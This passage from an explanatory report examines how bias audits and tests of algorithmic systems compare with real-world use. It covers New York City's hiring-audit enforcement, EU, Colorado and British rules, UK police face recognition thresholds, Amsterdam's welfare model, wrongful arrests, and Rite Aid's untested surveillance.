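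The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review could not have identified employers that had published nothing.

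The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Given how few complaints reached it, the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix the complaints process, check whether employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

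The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department also has a new research and analytics division, which could help it check audits. In a speech shortly before an October 2026 City Council hearing on AI, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

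The department is better equipped than it was during the Comptroller's review, and its commissioner wants to use its powers. More published audits, and a department that starts looking for employers that haven't published one, would be better evidence of enforcement.

### The EU, Colorado and Britain

Few other laws require an independent bias audit before use.

| Rules | Check before use | Who does it | Consequence |
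|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: hiring software | Bias audit, repeated yearly | Independent auditor | Fines for having no audit, but none for a bad result |
| EU: high-risk biometric systems | Assessment that includes bias in the data | Outside assessor, or the provider if it follows official standards | No legal sale without the assessment, and possible fines |
| EU: hiring, credit and benefits systems | The same assessment | The provider | The same |
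| Colorado: automated decisions about people | No bias audit | Nobody | State action over breaches of other duties |
| Britain: police technology (planned) | Independent bias test, timing not settled | Not settled | Possible court injunction against a police force |

The EU's AI Act calls a system "high-risk" if it could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Its Article 43 lets companies that make hiring, credit scoring and public benefits systems carry out the required assessment themselves. Providers of high-risk biometric systems must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, only if they have not fully applied official European standards or if no such standards exist. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator takes the notified body's place. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing safety assessment, which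 often involves an outside body.

The EU AI Act classes one-to-many face search as high-risk, but not one-to-one checks that only confirm a person's identity. An EU airport gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo could therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules even if its error rates differ widely between demographic groups. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, but it sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require providers to publish an impact ratio or error rates by race. A notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests must run its own.

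These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than New York City can impose.

Colorado has moved away from testing. Its 2024 law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to assess the risk of discrimination every year, though they could have done the assessments themselves. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. These steps may help people correct mistakes in their own cases, but finding a gap between groups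 requires comparing many cases.

The British government has proposed stricter rules, but they are not yet law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises an independent watchdog and a requirement that police technology be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. A code of practice will have to settle the details, most importantly how large a gap between groups would count as a failure. In its announcement, the Home Office describes a new algorithm as proven to be "without bias", but tests on about 400 volunteers could not support that claim.

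## What happened when tested systems were used

British police were using Cognitec's software to search the Police National Database before NPL tested the software, and they still use it. The database holds about 19 million photos of people in custody, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Most searches start with an image from a source such as CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. A trained operator looks through the faces the software returns, and an investigating officer is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

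### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, according to documents seen by Liberty Investigates. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful, and the council reversed the change the following month.

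The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias. Whether the reversal was reasonable depends on what police lost in the 42 searches out of every 100 that no longer returned anyone. NPL's results allow a rough estimate. Suppose the threshold went from 0.80 to 0.90 (the Home Office and the council refused to say which setting police now use). In NPL's test, that change cut the share of true matches found from 99.0% to 91.9%. If the same held for police images, about 93% of the searches that had found the right person would still have done so. Since only 14 searches in 100 still returned anyone, at most 15 could have found the right person before. The other 41 or more of the 56 searches that originally returned someone would have returned only the wrong people.

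But police images are often far worse than NPL's portraits. A true match from a blurred still might score well below 0.90, so the higher threshold may also have removed many real leads. Checking a few hundred of the lost results against the outcome of each investigation would show which explanation is more accurate.

The public learned of the bias in December 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had known for only about a week. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) complained that the software had gone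 into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

The Home Office replied that trained people check every possible match and police had reissued their training and guidance. It asked the police inspectorate to investigate and said replacement software would undergo operational testing in early 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office said forces could start using the replacement "from next year". Police will therefore have used the old software for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

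Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live face recognition cameras after academics found that they were "significantly more likely" to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirmed the pause. Such a difference can mean that wanted people of one race are more likely to be caught than those of another, though it does not by itself show that people of that race are more likely to be mistaken for someone else.

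### Worse photographs and a much larger database

According to the Home Office, the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, but that figure comes from NPL's photos of cooperative volunteers and applies only when the right person is in the database. In Scotland, almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Both figures can be true because the person in a CCTV image may never have been arrested, the image may be too poor to use, or an operator may have rejected everyone the software returned. Without knowing how often each of these happens, nobody can work out from the Scottish figure how many true matches the software missed.

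The photos in the database can be poor too. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that custody photos were too small and lost more detail when compressed. This was an old problem across Britain. In 2017 the biometrics commissioner, Paul Wiles, warned that the uneven quality of custody photos risked "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. If one force's photos are worse than another's and the two areas differ in racial makeup, this can also create a gap in accuracy between racial groups that a test on uniform portraits would not reveal.

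The size of the database matters even more for false matches. NPL searched about 180,000 photos, while the national database has 19 million, roughly 100 times as many. For a database that large and a threshold of 0.80, the search formula turns NPL's false positive rates of 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people into about 4% and over 99%. These are crude estimates, and the second is probably too high, because a minority of volunteers caused the false matches and the real database has a different racial mix from NPL's. But they show why an operator who read only NPL's figures would underestimate how often a real search returns an innocent person. The ratio between the groups can also shrink, here from about 140 to 24, even as the number of errors rises sharply in both.

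Some of the people in the database should not be there. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police must delete photos they were holding unlawfully, and a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that there were "probably several million" of them, according to Computer Weekly. Each of these photos gives the software another chance to match an innocent person. NPL's test could not measure the effect on the people concerned.

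### A correction that worked only on old data

Amsterdam's experience with a welfare model shows that a change in the people a model assesses can undo a careful correction for bias, even when the software stays the same. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. The developers trained it on the results of past investigations.

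Before launch, the city found that the model wrongly flagged people from immigrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. On the old data, the corrected model treated the groups much more equally. When the city tried it on live applications in 2023, the model showed a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city dropped the project.

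A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model flags everyone who has had several recent addresses. In the old records, this includes 30% of honest immigrant applicants and 10% of honest Dutch ones. The developers retrain the model so that it flags people with irregular income instead. In the same records, 15% of honest applicants in each group have irregular income, so the gap disappears.

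| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Immigrant | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, old records | 30% | 10% |
| Corrected model, old records | 15% | 15% |
| Corrected model, new applicants | 12% | 20% |

By the time the model is in use, more Dutch freelancers have applied, and 20% of honest Dutch applicants have irregular income, compared with 12% of honest immigrant applicants. The model now wrongly flags more Dutch people, although it follows the same rule as before. The correction had balanced the errors for an earlier set of applicants, so they could become unbalanced when the applicants changed.

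Amsterdam's old records were especially likely to differ from its new applications because they covered people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. Chance can also affect the results of a small pilot. If a model wrongly flags 15% of honest applicants in each of two groups, a test of 100 from each group could still show a gap of ten percentage points in either direction. A city that reweights the model again after every such gap may be correcting for noise. It needs to check each correction on new applicants, with enough of them to tell a real gap from an accidental one.

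Amsterdam's pilot served its purpose because the city measured the model's errors by group on live welfare cases and stopped the project before relying on the model. Stopping it did not make the city's welfare checks fair, since caseworkers can be biased too.

### What officers do with a possible match

The British government defends its police searches by pointing to human review, which NPL did not test. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police, examined that review in a report published in November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is a search that starts from an existing image.) Some made too few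 further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Someone therefore had to decide whether a face was the right one in about 216,000 searches. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, adds that police did not always record their use of the technology, so an innocent person could become a suspect with no record of why.

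Even reliable reviewers would not remove the racial gap. Suppose the software returns a wrong candidate in 1% of searches for one group and 10% for another, and reviewers reject nine in ten wrong candidates from both. The error rates fall to 0.1% and 1%, but the second group still faces ten times the risk. Reviewing is also hard because the software searches millions of photos for the faces most like the suspect's, so a wrong candidate at the top of the list may be the closest lookalike in the country.

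Alvi Choudhury's arrest shows how the two kinds of error can combine. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police arrested the software engineer at home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. The software had matched him with a man in CCTV footage who, Choudhury said, looked about ten years younger and had no beard. He offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for nearly ten hours. His photo was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

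The force said that officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the software's match. It also admitted to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology. Both could be true, since the officers would have had no reason to look at a man in Southampton without the software's suggestion, but could still have prevented his night in custody by rejecting the match.

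Two earlier American cases followed a similar course. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search using a grainy image from the shop's security camera had returned an old driving licence photo of him. Police then showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked Williams. Because she relied on the same video as the software, she could repeat its mistake, so her choice did not independently confirm the match. Police held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, whom the ACLU represented, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on the basis of a face recognition result alone, or go straight from such a result to a photo line-up.

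Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019. A man suspected of shoplifting at a hotel had given police a false driving licence and driven off. Police were led to Parks by a search using the photo on the licence. He had been about 30 miles away, and later found a money transfer receipt that proved it. Prosecutors took most of a year to drop the case. In both cases, police could have discovered the error before the arrest by asking basic questions about where the suspect had been, however inaccurate the software was.

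By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Most of the people arrested were not white, although one was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. Nine cases can't show how much of the racial imbalance comes from the software. Police may search for Black suspects more often, hold more photos of Black people or check matches less carefully when the suspect is Black, and any of these could produce the same pattern.

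### Rite Aid and the absence of testing

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, or asked whether its supplier had. Staff added low-quality images to the watchlist, including some from security cameras and phones. When the system raised an alert, employees might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

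The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid failed to monitor false matches after deployment. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person on the watchlist, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Nobody visits that many stores across the country in five days, so nearly all of those alerts must have been wrong. Rite Aid could have found many such errors by counting the alerts for each person daily, without identifying any shoppers.

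The Federation of American Scientists notes that false matches were more common in Rite Aid stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Because this compares stores rather than individual customers, it can't separate the software's errors from the effects of any worse cameras or watchlist photos in those areas. The cause made little difference to the customers. Even if the software had done well in NIST's tests, Rite Aid would have needed its own trial to check the cameras, photos and staff.

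Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that bars it from using face recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. Rite Aid never measured the errors, whereas British police chiefs had measurements and still went back to the old threshold. More testing would have helped Rite Aid's customers, but the people in the British database needed someone with the power to make police act on the results.

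### Errors that never reach the records

Records of systems in use cover the real cameras, people and decisions that tests leave out, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. In February 2020, the Security Industry Association wrote that there was no known mistaken arrest. US police had already arrested Williams and Parks by then, but their cases became widely known only later that year.

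British police forces had also reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, according to the documents seen by Liberty Investigates. But nobody knew how many innocent people officers had questioned after a false match. South Wales Police later paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours following the use of face recognition. In Choudhury's case, an officer told him there was no need to raise it as "part of wider organisational learning", since a review of the technology was already under way. If other officers do the same, a force can make several such arrests and still report that it has learned of none.

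Missed matches are even less visible. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts from its live cameras in 2024–25, of which 2,067 (99.5%) were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That percentage does not measure how many of the wanted people who passed the cameras were recognised. If the cameras recognised 89%, the rate NPL measured for the force's software in its street test, then wanted people walked past unrecognised about 255 times. A count of alerts would not include those misses, so the force could not tell from it whether most of them involved women or Black men.

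The same applies to welfare checks. An agency that investigates only the people its model flags will learn how many of them were honest, but not how many dishonest applicants the model missed. If the model rarely flags one group, the agency will find little fraud there, and the next model it trains on those records may flag that group even less.

Organisations can fill some of these gaps by adding cases with known answers. A police force can put volunteers on a watchlist and have them walk past its cameras during normal operations, as NPL did in London and Cardiff. A welfare agency can investigate a small random sample of applications whatever their scores, which also shows whether the model does better than chance. Both still depend on good records of what staff did with each result. When the ICO audited police forces in 2026, it found compliance was weaker for searches of stored images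 than for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator asked for clearer records and for checks on accuracy and bias. A useful record of each search would include the threshold, the image quality, the reviewer's decision and whether the match was correct, so that an auditor could tell software faults from users' mistakes.
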